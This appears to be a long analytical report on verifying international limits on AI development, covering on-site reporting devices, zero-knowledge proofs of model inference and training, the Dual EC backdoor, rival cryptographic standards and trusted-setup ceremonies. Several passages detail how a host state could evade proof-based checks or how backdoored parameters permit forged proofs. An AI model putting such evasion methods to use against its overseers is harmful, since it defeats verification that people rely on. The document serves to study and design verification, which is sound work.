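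A host has good reason to prefer a device that only reports. If that device fails or a rival takes control of it, the host may suffer a leak or a false accusation, but its computers keep running. The host can also leave the agreement with its computing power intact. If the device can stop chips, a fault, a stolen key or a political dispute could shut down hospitals, banks and military systems that depend on AI. A rival would have the most reason to cause a shutdown during a crisis. China already distrusts American chips partly because it fears they could be switched off remotely.

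The host would also find some reporting devices much easier to certify than others. A clamp around a power cable can't turn off the power, and a passive splitter can't block the light in a fibre for long without someone noticing. Engineers can confirm this by looking at how the device is connected, whatever software it runs. A guarantee processor is harder to certify, even if its rules only allow it to report, because all of the chip's data passes through it. If the processor fails, the chip is cut off, and a later update could let the processor cut the chip off deliberately. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose also handles live traffic, so its failure could disconnect a data centre, though the chips inside could keep computing.

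Reports alone would warn an inspecting state of a violation but not prevent it. A device that stopped chips automatically could prevent one even in a data centre that nobody had found, as long as all the chips there contained it. In the earlier example, a hundred thousand chips would take about 29 days to reach the cap, so a report on the first day would leave four weeks to respond. That may be enough time for diplomacy, but not for building a rival data centre.

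Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which chips would need regularly renewed licences, issued by a small set of the host's own chips. The inspecting state would monitor all communication with those licensing chips, so it would know about every licence but could not refuse one. The host would still have to guard the licensing chips, because an enemy that destroyed them could stop the rest from working. Spares in secure locations would reduce that risk, provided the inspecting state could monitor them too.

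## What does a mathematical proof leave to be trusted?

Network taps, power sensors and guarantee processors all have to sit in the host's data centre, where each side worries that the other has tampered with them. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that the host makes on its own machines and any government can check on an ordinary computer, even years later. No foreigner has to enter a building, and the model stays secret. An honest host also has less reason to fear a false accusation, because a proof gives a hostile government no ambiguous readings to interpret. In theory, a suspicious state should find this the easiest of the three methods to accept.

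### From a model to a proof

In the earlier example, a rule bars anyone from releasing a model that scores above 60 on an agreed test of hacking ability. The host wants to prove, without showing the model to anyone, that it scored 60 or below.

1. The host publishes a commitment, here a short string computed from the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) and a random number. It must be *binding*, so that the host can't later substitute other weights, and *hiding*, so that it reveals nothing about them.
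2. The two states agree on the exact computation, including the questions, how the model picks each word and how a program marks the answers.
3. The host runs the test, records the intermediate values and commits to that record as well. The record can be enormous. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts it at about 600 billion numbers for one long text and a model with 32 billion weights.
4. The host proves that the record obeys the rules of the computation, for example that each product really is the product of its inputs.
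5. The inspecting state checks the proof against the published commitments.

The fourth step works because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The inspecting state would have to repeat the whole test to check every multiplication, so the host encodes the record in polynomials that match if the record is correct and differ if it contains even one error. If *d* is about a million (2²⁰) and the test point is chosen at random from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, a false record passes with a probability of at most 2²⁰/2¹²⁴, or 2⁻¹⁰⁴. The host has to commit to the record before it knows the point, so it can't prepare for it. In practice, both sides derive the point from the commitments with a hash function, so they don't need to exchange messages.

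*Soundness* means that nobody can prove a false statement except with negligible probability. For the whole Sable system, Solberg calculates this probability as 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

A proof can be sound and still reveal secret information. To make it zero-knowledge, the host also has to use random numbers to mask the values the verifier sees. Sable doesn't do this, so each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. So a host would have to check that the system it was offered is zero-knowledge.

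### What proofs cost in 2026

Proofs about running a finished model now require much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a fairly small model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which can handle a model more than fifty times larger. The paper suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Solberg gives FlashProve's speed in a comparison with Sable. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports how long it takes to prove small samples of training work.

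| System | Model size (weights) | Work proved | Proving time | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens (word fragments) | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | About 9 seconds each | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | A 512-token sample of training | 131 seconds, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights | Yes |

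The systems ran on different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. Checking is much faster than proving. One processor core can check a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens in 19 seconds.

Making a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives a figure of 71 to 93 times for FlashProve. That is too slow for any company to prove every reply, but proving one reply in a thousand would add only 4 to 9 per cent to its computing. As with the sampled devices, 300 random checks would probably expose a forbidden model that wrote 1 per cent of the replies. The host would have to commit to all its replies before the inspecting state picked the sample.

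Other checks take much less computation, but they give up secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes one in which the host commits to a run in about 6 milliseconds and then opens a random part of it. The opened part includes some of the model's weights, and a state guarding its best model would be very unlikely to agree to reveal them.

Proving training takes far more computation. At the speed zkLLMPoT achieved on its largest model, proving a run on ten trillion tokens would take about 80,000 years on the same equipment, so any practical scheme has to prove only a sample of the run. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that the host commit to its work as it trains and later prove only the steps an auditor picks at random. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run. Earlier estimates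 put the overhead at about 500,000 times.

Their estimate leaves out the cost of making the proofs. It also covers only the first stage of training, and only models that use all their weights for every token, which many leading models don't do. The team lists thirteen unsolved problems and expects a deployable demonstration to take about three years.

### The gap between the proof and the machine

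As Song points out, a proof about an AI model shows that someone has a valid record of a computation, but not which chips did the work. This hardly matters for catching a company that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, because making a valid record costs at least as much as serving customers honestly. But that cost wouldn't deter a state that wants to hide a training run, since it isn't trying to save money.

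The host of a site with a hundred thousand of the chips in the earlier example could use ten thousand for permitted work and give valid proofs for all of it, while the other ninety thousand trained a forbidden model and passed the cap of 10²⁶ operations in about 32 days. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks. Proofs help only with the first, which is checking that declared computing follows the rules. The second is checking that there is no undeclared computing at known or hidden sites.

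A host could also prove that one model passed the hacking test and then release another. If the released model is on public sale, the inspecting state can check for this remotely by querying it as an ordinary customer and asking for proof that the replies came from the committed weights. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, so the inspecting state would want a stricter setting. It would also have no way to sample a model that an army or a laboratory kept for its own use.

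Rounding creates a more technical gap. Proof systems work with exact whole numbers, but AI chips usually round decimals, so their results can vary slightly with the order of the operations. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove statements about a whole-number copy of the model. Sable's copy of the 32-billion-weight model picked the same next token as the original in 86 per cent of cases. Unless the host served the copy, the proof would describe a different model from the one people used.

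Song's alternative checks random samples of the original calculation and tolerates small rounding differences. But with the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the calculation and still pass. States could choose stricter settings, which would require more resources.

For training, the gap is wider, because no outsider sees any output until the run is over. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a host that produces all the commitments itself could fabricate a consistent set for a run that never took place. They therefore propose that the auditor install its own taps on the cables between servers. The host would have to prove that the training procedure it committed to produced exactly the traffic the taps recorded.

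A network tap is a good way to connect the proof to real machines, but it puts a foreign device back in the data centre and revives the argument over who builds it. The team also describes a version in which the network cards sign a record of the traffic, so nobody has to install a tap. They concede that this version would be weaker against an adversary who could tamper with firmware or the supply chain. Neither version can detect traffic between chips inside the same server.

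### Mistakes in the software and in the rule

A proof system can accept false statements because of a small programming error. Many systems do arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, as a clock does at twelve. If the numbers wrapped at 31, a program checking that a total was below 10 would accept 40, because 40 − 31 = 9. Sable's numbers wrap at about two billion, and some steps in running a large model produce numbers close to that. Solberg therefore added limits throughout the system to prevent wrapping, and tested them with forgeries. The system rejected the forgeries, but would have accepted them if some of the limits had been loosened or removed.

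FlashProve's developers used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that their protocol is sound and does not reveal secret information. They tested the programs that carry it out but did not prove them correct, so the programs could still contain mistakes.

Rival states can divide this problem more easily for software than for hardware, because each can write the program whose errors would mainly endanger it. The inspecting state can write the program that checks the proofs, and the host can write the one that makes them, where an error could leak the model. Both states would still rely on the same design, so each would want its own specialists to study it.

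China has such specialists, so Beijing would not have to take an American company's word that a proof system was sound. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a system developed at Zhejiang University. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports proving a complete run of an AI coding assistant in about 100 seconds and checking the proof in 0.28 seconds.

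A proof that a host followed a rule doesn't show that the rule was well chosen. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, researchers can't yet examine the inner workings of advanced models well enough to verify them for others. A host can therefore prove a test score or a number of operations, but nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" as a statement to be proved. The board also notes that basic facts such as a country's computing capacity can reveal other strategic information. Even a proof that a host had stayed under the cap might therefore reveal more to a rival than the host wanted.

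### Warheads and preloaded detectors

Arms control researchers have tried to apply the same idea to physical objects. The Trilateral Initiative's information barrier relied on electronics to conceal the secret it had measured. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a check in which the detectors never record the secret.

In their method, inspectors send neutrons through a warhead to detectors on the far side. The pattern of neutrons that get through would normally reveal the design. But before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count, so that a genuine warhead will bring them all to the same total. If the agreed total is 1,000, the host preloads 700 where it expects 300 neutrons and 200 where it expects 800. A genuine warhead then produces an image that is flat, apart from random variation of about 32 either way, and contains no information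 about the design. A fake that let 450 neutrons through to the detector preloaded with 700 would produce a count of 1,150, far too high to be chance. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, compares the process to laying a photograph over its own negative, which gives an even grey.

The host could cheat by preloading detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the host has to offer several sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the suspect item and which on a reference warhead. If the host had matched one of two sets to the fake, that set would have an even chance of being used on the reference warhead, where the image would not be flat. The host's chance of getting away with this ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The inspector trusts the result because the choice was random, much as a verifier trusts a proof because the test point was random.

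*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment with detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The detectors contain no electronics, so the host can't tamper with them electronically after the inspector has chosen, and the inspector can't use hidden electronics to learn the preloaded pattern. In 2018 physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a method that disguised the signal before it reached the detectors, using a foil whose composition only the host knew. Neither experiment used a real warhead, but the 2018 method could tell a stand-in for a genuine warhead from a stand-in for a fake.

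These methods show only that two objects match, so inspectors would again have to make sure the reference was genuine, perhaps by picking a warhead at random from a deployed missile. An AI proof depends on its commitment in much the same way.

The warhead methods suggest that rivals might accept equipment that never holds a secret more readily than equipment that holds one and is supposed to protect it. Preloading would rarely work in data centres, because the host would have to know in advance what a tap would record. The random choice carries over much better, and AI proof systems already rely on it.

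No treaty uses either warhead method, so there is little evidence yet that rival governments would accept them. Interest in related cryptography has been mostly Western. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a way to track warheads with cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. American agencies and five European governments funded the work. The paper leaves China's and India's systems for future study.

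### Which rules suit proofs best?

When the inspecting state asks only for a proof, the host has much less reason to object to letting foreigners onto its territory or handing over its model and data. It can still ask whether the algorithms contain a hidden weakness and who generated the public parameters. It can also object to any device that ties the proof to its machines, though only some rules require one.

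A cap on training needs such a device, or inspectors in its place, but a rule about models on public sale does not, because the inspecting state can collect replies and proofs itself. States that like proofs because they keep foreigners out might therefore accept a rule about models on sale years before a cap on training. The UN board recommends a similar order. It would begin with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails (records that a host would find difficult to falsify), because checks built into chips would take several years to deploy.

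## Would rivals trust each other's cryptographic standards?

A zero-knowledge proof relies on a hash function, and often on an elliptic curve or other constants that somebody had to choose. Chip signatures and commitments rely on similar building blocks. Rival states can study a published algorithm but may still worry that its designers know of a weakness everyone else has missed. An American standard from 2006 shows the worry is reasonable.

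### A random number generator with a hidden key

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is an algorithm from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of such numbers. It works with points on an elliptic curve, which a computer can add. Multiplying a point P by a whole number s, written sP, means adding s copies of P. This is quick even when s has more than 70 digits, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to find s from P and sP.

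The standard sets two public points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s as its internal state. It repeats two steps:

1. It computes sQ and takes the point's x-coordinate, a 256-bit number. It drops the first 16 bits and outputs the other 240.
2. It computes sP, and the x-coordinate of that point becomes the next state.

There is always some number d for which P = dQ. Anyone who knows d can multiply sQ by it to get sP, the generator's next state, because d × sQ = s × dQ = sP. They can then predict everything the generator will produce. With ordinary numbers, if Q is 7 and d is 5, then P is 35. If the state s is 9, then sQ is 63, and multiplying that by d gives 315, which is also sP, or 9 × 35. Anyone could find the state in this example by dividing 63 by 7, but on the curve only someone who knows d can get from sQ to sP.

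Dropping 16 bits barely protects the generator. An attacker can try all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, about half of which match a point on the curve. The attacker then multiplies each of those points by d and keeps the candidate that correctly predicts the next output. If the designers had dropped half of the 256 bits, the attacker would have had to try 2¹²⁸ values, which is far too many.

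Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack in August 2007. To test it, they replaced Q with a point whose secret, d, they knew, and 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state every time. In their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, they stressed that they were not accusing anyone of planting a backdoor. They did not know how the designers had chosen Q. But a designer who picks d first can easily calculate a matching Q, while an outsider who sees only P and Q can't find d.

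Common internet protocols send some random numbers openly and use later ones to make secret keys, so an eavesdropper often sees enough to start the attack. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) summarises tests on real software, again with a substituted Q. A cluster of 16 processors broke connections in one product in under three seconds and took about three hours in the worst case for another.

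### How Dual EC became a standard

John Kelsey, a cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. A colleague on the project replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating Q openly and had told him not to discuss it. The NSA later said it had produced the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST published the standard in 2006 with the NSA's points. Users could generate their own points, but NIST's testing programme would not certify their products if they did.

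The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already adopted Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries voting had approved an ISO draft without it. The United States objected to the whole draft and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO based its 2005 standard on the American text.

NIST replied to the 2007 warning that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. In September 2013, newspapers reported on NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden, which appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. In April 2014, NIST (2014) removed the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public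 confidence, and later made the removal final.

The memos and the NSA's opposition to generating Q openly make a deliberate backdoor by far the most likely explanation, although nobody has published d. A former NSA technical director has said that the agency wanted the algorithm for its own use and didn't mind others choosing different points, but that doesn't explain why it opposed generating Q openly, which would have had no downside for it.

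The American company Juniper added Dual EC to its network security devices in 2008, using its own Q, which it has never explained. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced that Q with another. Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015. Whoever knew the secret behind the new Q could decrypt customers' private connections. Juniper had added a second generator to mask Dual EC's output, but a programming error kept it from running, and the laboratory that certified the product missed this. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) point out that no test of the output could have exposed the switch, because the output looked just as random as before.

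Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributed the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. It also reported that the Pentagon had made Dual EC a condition of some contracts, despite the doubts of Juniper's engineers. China's foreign ministry rejected such accusations and called the United States a thief crying "catch the thief". CyberScoop noted that the US government had published no assessment of who was responsible.

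If Bloomberg is right, Chinese hackers took over an American backdoor in a product that American agencies used. A state tempted to weaken an algorithm for a treaty should expect its rival to look for the weakness and perhaps exploit it.

### Distrust among allies and rivals

The NSA soon felt the consequences when the United States proposed two of the agency's ciphers to ISO in 2014. The ciphers, Simon and Speck, were designed for small devices and had been published the year before. The NSA did not at first explain how it had designed them, and ISO's experts were especially suspicious of the number of rounds (a cipher scrambles its input in repeated rounds, and more rounds usually make it harder to break). In 2017 the designers published an explanation, which said that at least 25 per cent of the rounds in every version were beyond the reach of known attacks. Critics within ISO used the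 same document to calculate a figure as low as 12.5 per cent for some versions.

ISO dropped the proposal in April 2018. In the first consultation, Russia supported the American ciphers, while Germany and Norway, both American allies, opposed them. NSA officials attested that they knew of no way to exploit either cipher, and nobody has published an attack on the full versions. In November 2018 ISO adopted both for radio-frequency identification tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. The ciphers may well be sound, but after Dual EC the agency could no longer expect even American allies to trust its assurances.

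China and Russia have standards of their own, which their government systems generally have to use:

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | ECDSA, ML-DSA | SM2 | GOST R 34.10-2012 |
| Hash function | SHA-256, SHA-3 | SM3 | Streebog |
| Cipher | AES | SM4 | Kuznyechik, Magma |
| Main question about its origins | NSA gave no source for the ECDSA curves | No published source for the SM2 curve | Hidden structure in a table that Streebog and Kuznyechik share |

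China kept the SM4 cipher secret while trying to make foreign companies use it in wireless equipment, then published it in 2006. ISO has since adopted SM2, SM3 and SM4. That gives foreign engineers a common specification, but it doesn't show that the algorithms are safe, since ISO also adopted Dual EC.

Better evidence comes from rivals who try to break each other's algorithms. In 2005 a team led by the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun found a serious weakness in SHA-1, an American hash function used worldwide. Wang later led the design of SM3, a Chinese hash function. Researchers outside China have studied SM3 and the Chinese cipher SM4 for years without publishing an attack on the full versions.

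Russia's algorithms have given foreigners more reason for concern. The FSB, Russia's security service, helped to design Streebog and Kuznyechik, which both use the same substitution table, a list that replaces each of 256 possible values with another. The designers had indicated that they generated the table at random, but in 2019 the French cryptographer Léo Perrin showed that it has a strong algebraic structure. There are about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ ways to arrange such a table, and only about 2⁸³ have this structure, so the chance of getting one at random is about 1 in 2¹⁶⁰¹, far too small for coincidence.

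Perrin could not turn the structure into an attack, and nobody else has published one. The designers may have wanted a table that was efficient in hardware. But their account of its origin can't be right, so a Western government would have little reason to rely on Streebog alone to check Russian commitments. The FSB has a similar reason to avoid NSA algorithms.

China has also decided not to rely on American standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after an eight-year international competition. In February 2025 China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited designers worldwide to propose alternatives. Fear of backdoors is one plausible motive, but China also promotes its own technology in fields where backdoors are not a concern.

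### Can designers prove that a constant is innocent?

Designers often derive constants from something everyone knows, such as the digits of π, to try to show that they had no freedom to cheat. This helps only if they also had little choice of method. Suppose a designer could pick from 20 famous constants, 10 hash functions, 50 ways of writing the constant and 100 ways of using the result, which makes a million possible recipes. If a secret weakness affects one curve in a million, the designer can search privately for a recipe that produces a weak curve and publish only that one.

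Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, studied how an attacker could choose a secretly weak curve that still met the public's criteria for an acceptable one. They showed that innocent-looking recipes could produce curves with "BADA55" among the digits of their constants. Two rival states could prevent each other from trying recipes until one gave a weak curve by agreeing on the recipe before either could calculate the result, or by including a random number from each side.

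The NSA did neither for the curves in NIST's signature standard, ECDSA. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the agency supplied "seeds", the starting numbers that determine the curves, without explanation. People argued about the seeds for 26 years after the standard appeared in 2000. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic found that the seeds came from a standard random number generator, which had been started with dates and times in 1997 and 1998.

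According to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), the NSA would have had barely 2³⁰ options even if it had picked the best second in a two-year period (about 2²⁶ seconds) and then any of the first 16 suitable curves. The most detailed theory of how the agency might have rigged the seeds required about 2⁷⁰ options. Valsorda rewrote the procedure independently and got the same seeds, and a Chinese or Russian cryptographer could do the same. Nobody has worked out why the NSA skipped about half of the valid seeds. The agency could have avoided most of the argument by publishing a few lines of code in 2000.

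Some newer algorithms avoid the problem by having no fixed constant worth rigging. ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum standard for agreeing on secret keys, generates a new large table of public numbers for each key. Shumow and Ferguson had suggested fixing Dual EC in a similar way, by having each user generate a new Q. Some proof systems likewise need only a hash function, but others need parameters made from secrets that someone must then destroy, which is a harder problem for two rivals.

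Open competitions address the wider suspicion that the designers know something others don't. A Belgian team designed AES, and mostly European researchers designed the first post-quantum standards, so the NSA would have had to rig other people's work while their competitors were examining it. Competitors also have good reason to find flaws. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, in about an hour on a single processor core. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer candidate for signatures. Both discoveries came before anyone depended on the algorithms.

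NIST, an American agency that has to consult the NSA, still makes the final choice in the competitions it runs. China's competition will have the same drawback for Americans. A joint competition would be the best answer technically, but choosing AES took almost four years and choosing the post-quantum standards took eight, which may be too long for an agreement on AI.

### Using both states' algorithms

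It would be quicker to use an American and a Chinese algorithm together, so that a cheat would have to break both. Whether this works depends on what the algorithms are for:

| Purpose | Method | What an attacker must break |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment that the host can't change | Publish both hashes side by side | Both hash functions |
| A signature that nobody can forge | Require both signatures | Both signature schemes |
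| Numbers that nobody can predict | Mix two independent streams | Both generators |
| A proof that a statement is true | Require two proofs, each using one state's hash function | Both hash functions, or the proof design they share |
| Secrecy of what is behind a hash or proof | Neither method above helps | Only one |

To change a committed record without anyone noticing, the host needs a *collision*, a second record with the same hash. If it publishes both a SHA-256 hash and an SM3 hash, the second record must match both. This protects against one function failing, but adds little strength if both are sound. A collision in one 256-bit function takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A 2004 result by Antoine Joux implies that about 2¹³⁵ are enough for a collision in two functions built like these, far fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ one might expect.

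Other ways of combining hashes are unsafe. If the states fed the output of SHA-256 into SM3, any two records with the same SHA-256 hash would also have the same final hash. Mixing the two outputs bit by bit into a single string would save space, but the designer of the second function could make it cancel out the first. Mixing works well for random numbers, provided that neither generator has access to the other's output. A state using Dual EC in such a mixture would have been safe even from someone who knew d.

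Secrecy, however, depends on both hashes, because either one might leak something about the host's record. The risk is small for a large model, since a 256-bit hash can reveal at most 256 bits about weights that fill billions of bytes. It is greater for a short secret such as a test score, which an outsider could guess and check against the hash. The random number in the commitment is meant to prevent such guessing, but the host would want to be confident in both hash functions before relying on it.

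The inspecting state must reject any log that carries only one of the two signatures, or a forger could leave out the one that is harder to forge. The two schemes should also depend on different mathematics. ECDSA and SM2 come from rival governments, but both rely on elliptic curves, so a general method for solving the underlying problem would break both. Pairing ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature, with a scheme that relies only on a hash function would be safer. Each state could use its own version of the hash-based scheme, one with SHA-256 and the other with SM3. An ML-DSA signature is about 3,300 bytes and a hash-based one is between about 8,000 and 50,000, which is negligible for a weekly log.

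As with proof software, the host should write its own code, because a program from the inspecting state might leak the host's other keys.

Combining algorithms takes a lot of computation when a zero-knowledge proof has to cover the hashing itself, for example to show that the model in the proof matches an ordinary published hash. Many proof systems turn a computation into simple equations and prove that all of them hold. One SHA-256 calculation on 64 bytes takes roughly 25,000 equations, and SM3, which has a similar structure, takes about as many. Poseidon, a hash function that European researchers designed for use inside proofs, needs about 250.

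A model with 32 billion two-byte weights fills a billion 64-byte blocks. Hashing it inside a proof would take about 2.5 × 10¹¹ equations with Poseidon, 2.5 × 10¹³ with SHA-256, and 5 × 10¹³ with SHA-256 and SM3 together, or about 200 times as many as with Poseidon alone. Newer proof systems narrow the gap. Poseidon needs the fewest equations, but cautious governments would trust it least because it is much newer than SHA-256.

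The states can avoid most of this computation by keeping the hashing outside the proof, where a computer can run both hash functions on the whole model in minutes. The host could then prove the same claim twice, once with each state's hash function, which would take about twice as much computing as one proof. For the AI systems described earlier, proving one reply in a thousand this way would add roughly 8 to 18 per cent to the host's computing, instead of 4 to 9 per cent.

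Combining the two algorithms might also satisfy both bureaucracies. NIST's rules allow a certified product to use an unapproved algorithm alongside an approved one, so an American data centre could add SM3 without giving up SHA-256. A Chinese official could tell superiors that the system did not depend on American cryptography. Neither government would have to say it trusted the other's standard, so this is the easiest remedy to agree on quickly.

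### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, another leading American AI company. While testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms.

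Anthropic and OpenAI had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Three days earlier, the government had issued two notices that were hard to reconcile, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In one, three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was genuine.

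There are good reasons to keep such methods secret while banks and hospitals replace their software. But a Chinese or Russian official can conclude that the US government knew of the weaknesses first and may have been able to read foreign messages in the meantime. Without dates, nobody outside can tell how long it had this advantage. The official also can't tell whether the weaknesses affect SM2 or Russia's signature standard, since both rely on elliptic curves, as ECDSA does, and the companies did not say.

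There is only weak evidence for the more suspicious view that the NSA is steering everyone towards post-quantum standards it can already break. The agency wants America's own most sensitive networks to adopt them, mostly European teams designed them in public, and ML-KEM has no fixed point, like Dual EC's Q, that could have been chosen to match a secret key. The NSA also warned the public this time, whereas it promoted the flawed Dual EC. Still, the NSA's own use of an algorithm wouldn't prove its good faith, because a backdoor that needs a secret key is safe for whoever holds the key, at least until someone alters the backdoor to work with a different key, as happened at Juniper.

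Washington similarly worries that a Chinese company could make the same kind of discovery and report it only to Beijing. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days.

Forged signatures would be the most immediate danger to an AI agreement. An inspecting state that could forge a chip's signature could fabricate a log showing that the host had exceeded the cap of 10²⁶ operations, and the host would struggle to disprove it. A host with the same ability could hide a training run that had exceeded the cap. Requiring two signatures based on different mathematics would make both kinds of forgery much harder, even if one state had a secret lead in breaking one of the signature schemes.

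The parties would also need a way to retire an algorithm. They could let either state demand a replacement without giving a reason, so that a government that knew of a weakness would not have to reveal its methods. Monitoring would continue under the second algorithm in the meantime, so neither state could use a demand to stop the checks.

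## Can rivals jointly generate the parameters of a proof system?

Two states can each use their own hash function, but some proof systems also need a long list of shared public parameters. Someone has to generate these parameters from a secret number and then destroy the number, a process called a *trusted setup*. Anyone who keeps a copy of the number can later forge proofs of false statements. Two rivals would therefore need a way to generate the parameters without either learning the number.

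### What someone who knows the secret can do

In the proofs described earlier, the host encodes its record in polynomials, which the verifier compares at a random test point that the host can't know in advance. In a system with a trusted setup, every proof uses the same hidden test point, usually written τ (tau). The public parameters are a base number raised to the powers τ, τ², τ³ and so on, often with millions of entries. They let a host calculate with τ without learning its value.

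A toy version uses the base 2 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. If τ is 4, the first parameter is 2⁴, or 16. To commit to the polynomial x + 2, the host multiplies 16 by 2² and gets 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. Since 64 is 2⁶, and x + 2 equals 6 when x is 4, the host has raised 2 to the polynomial's value at τ without needing to know τ.

A host that knew τ could find another polynomial with the same value at τ, such as 2x − 2. Both polynomials have the commitment 18, so the host could commit to one record and later prove things about the other. In real parameters τ has more than 70 digits, but a host that knew it could still produce a false proof that a model had scored 55 on the agreed hacking test when it had scored 80, and the inspecting state could not tell that proof from a genuine one.

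If one state made the parameters, it could promise to delete τ, but it could not prove that it had kept no copy.

### How several parties make the parameters together

Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, in *Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs*, showed in 2015 how a group could generate parameters that are safe if at least one member is honest. Cryptographers call such an event a *ceremony*. Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, in *SoK*, describe the version that most projects now use, which works roughly as follows:

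1. A coordinator publishes starting parameters that contain no secret.
2. The first participant picks a random secret number. It raises the first parameter to that power, the second to the square of that power, the third to the cube, and so on.
3. It publishes the results, along with a proof that it knows its secret, used it consistently and did not choose zero, which would wipe out everyone else's contribution. It then destroys the secret.
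4. The next participant checks this work and does the same to the new parameters.

In the toy version, the starting value is 2. The first state picks 3 and publishes 2³, or 8. The second picks 5 and raises 8 to the fifth power, which gives 32,768 and leaves a remainder of 16. The combined secret is 3 × 5, or 15. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this small system, so 15 has the same effect as 4.)

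Even if the second state keeps its 5, it has to work out the 3 from the published 2 and 8. That is easy here, with only ten possibilities to try, but impractical with the much larger numbers used in real systems. Nobody can learn the combined secret without every participant's share. *Why and How zk-SNARK Works* (2019) explains that one honest participant is enough to protect the secret even if all the others collude, so a state that takes part needs to trust only itself.

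Two rivals wouldn't have to destroy their secrets to be safe from each other. If the United States kept its 3 and China kept its 5, neither could forge a proof without stealing the other's number. But the two could pool their secrets to forge one together, so other countries would want to contribute as well.

The proof in step 3 is needed because *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* (Bottinelli, 2020) warns that the last participant could otherwise discard all the earlier contributions. In the toy version, the second state could ignore the 8 and calculate 2⁴, which is also 16, and it would then know the whole secret. With real parameters, a state that did this could not complete the proof, because it would not know what power turns the first state's result into its own.

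The last participant can also try many secrets and publish whichever result it likes best. Some ceremonies prevent this by mixing in a public random number at the end, such as one calculated from a future Bitcoin block. Rivals might argue about the number's source, but they could leave it out, since *Snarky Ceremonies* (Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, 2021) proves that a simplified ceremony is secure without it.

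### The risks to the verifier and the host

Corrupted parameters can lead the inspecting state to accept false proofs, and they can make the host's proofs leak the secrets they are supposed to hide. In 2017 cryptographers found a flaw that allowed such leaks in software for selling digital goods, where the buyer generated the parameters. When the item for sale was a Sudoku solution, a dishonest buyer could choose parameters that made the seller's proof reveal part of it before payment.

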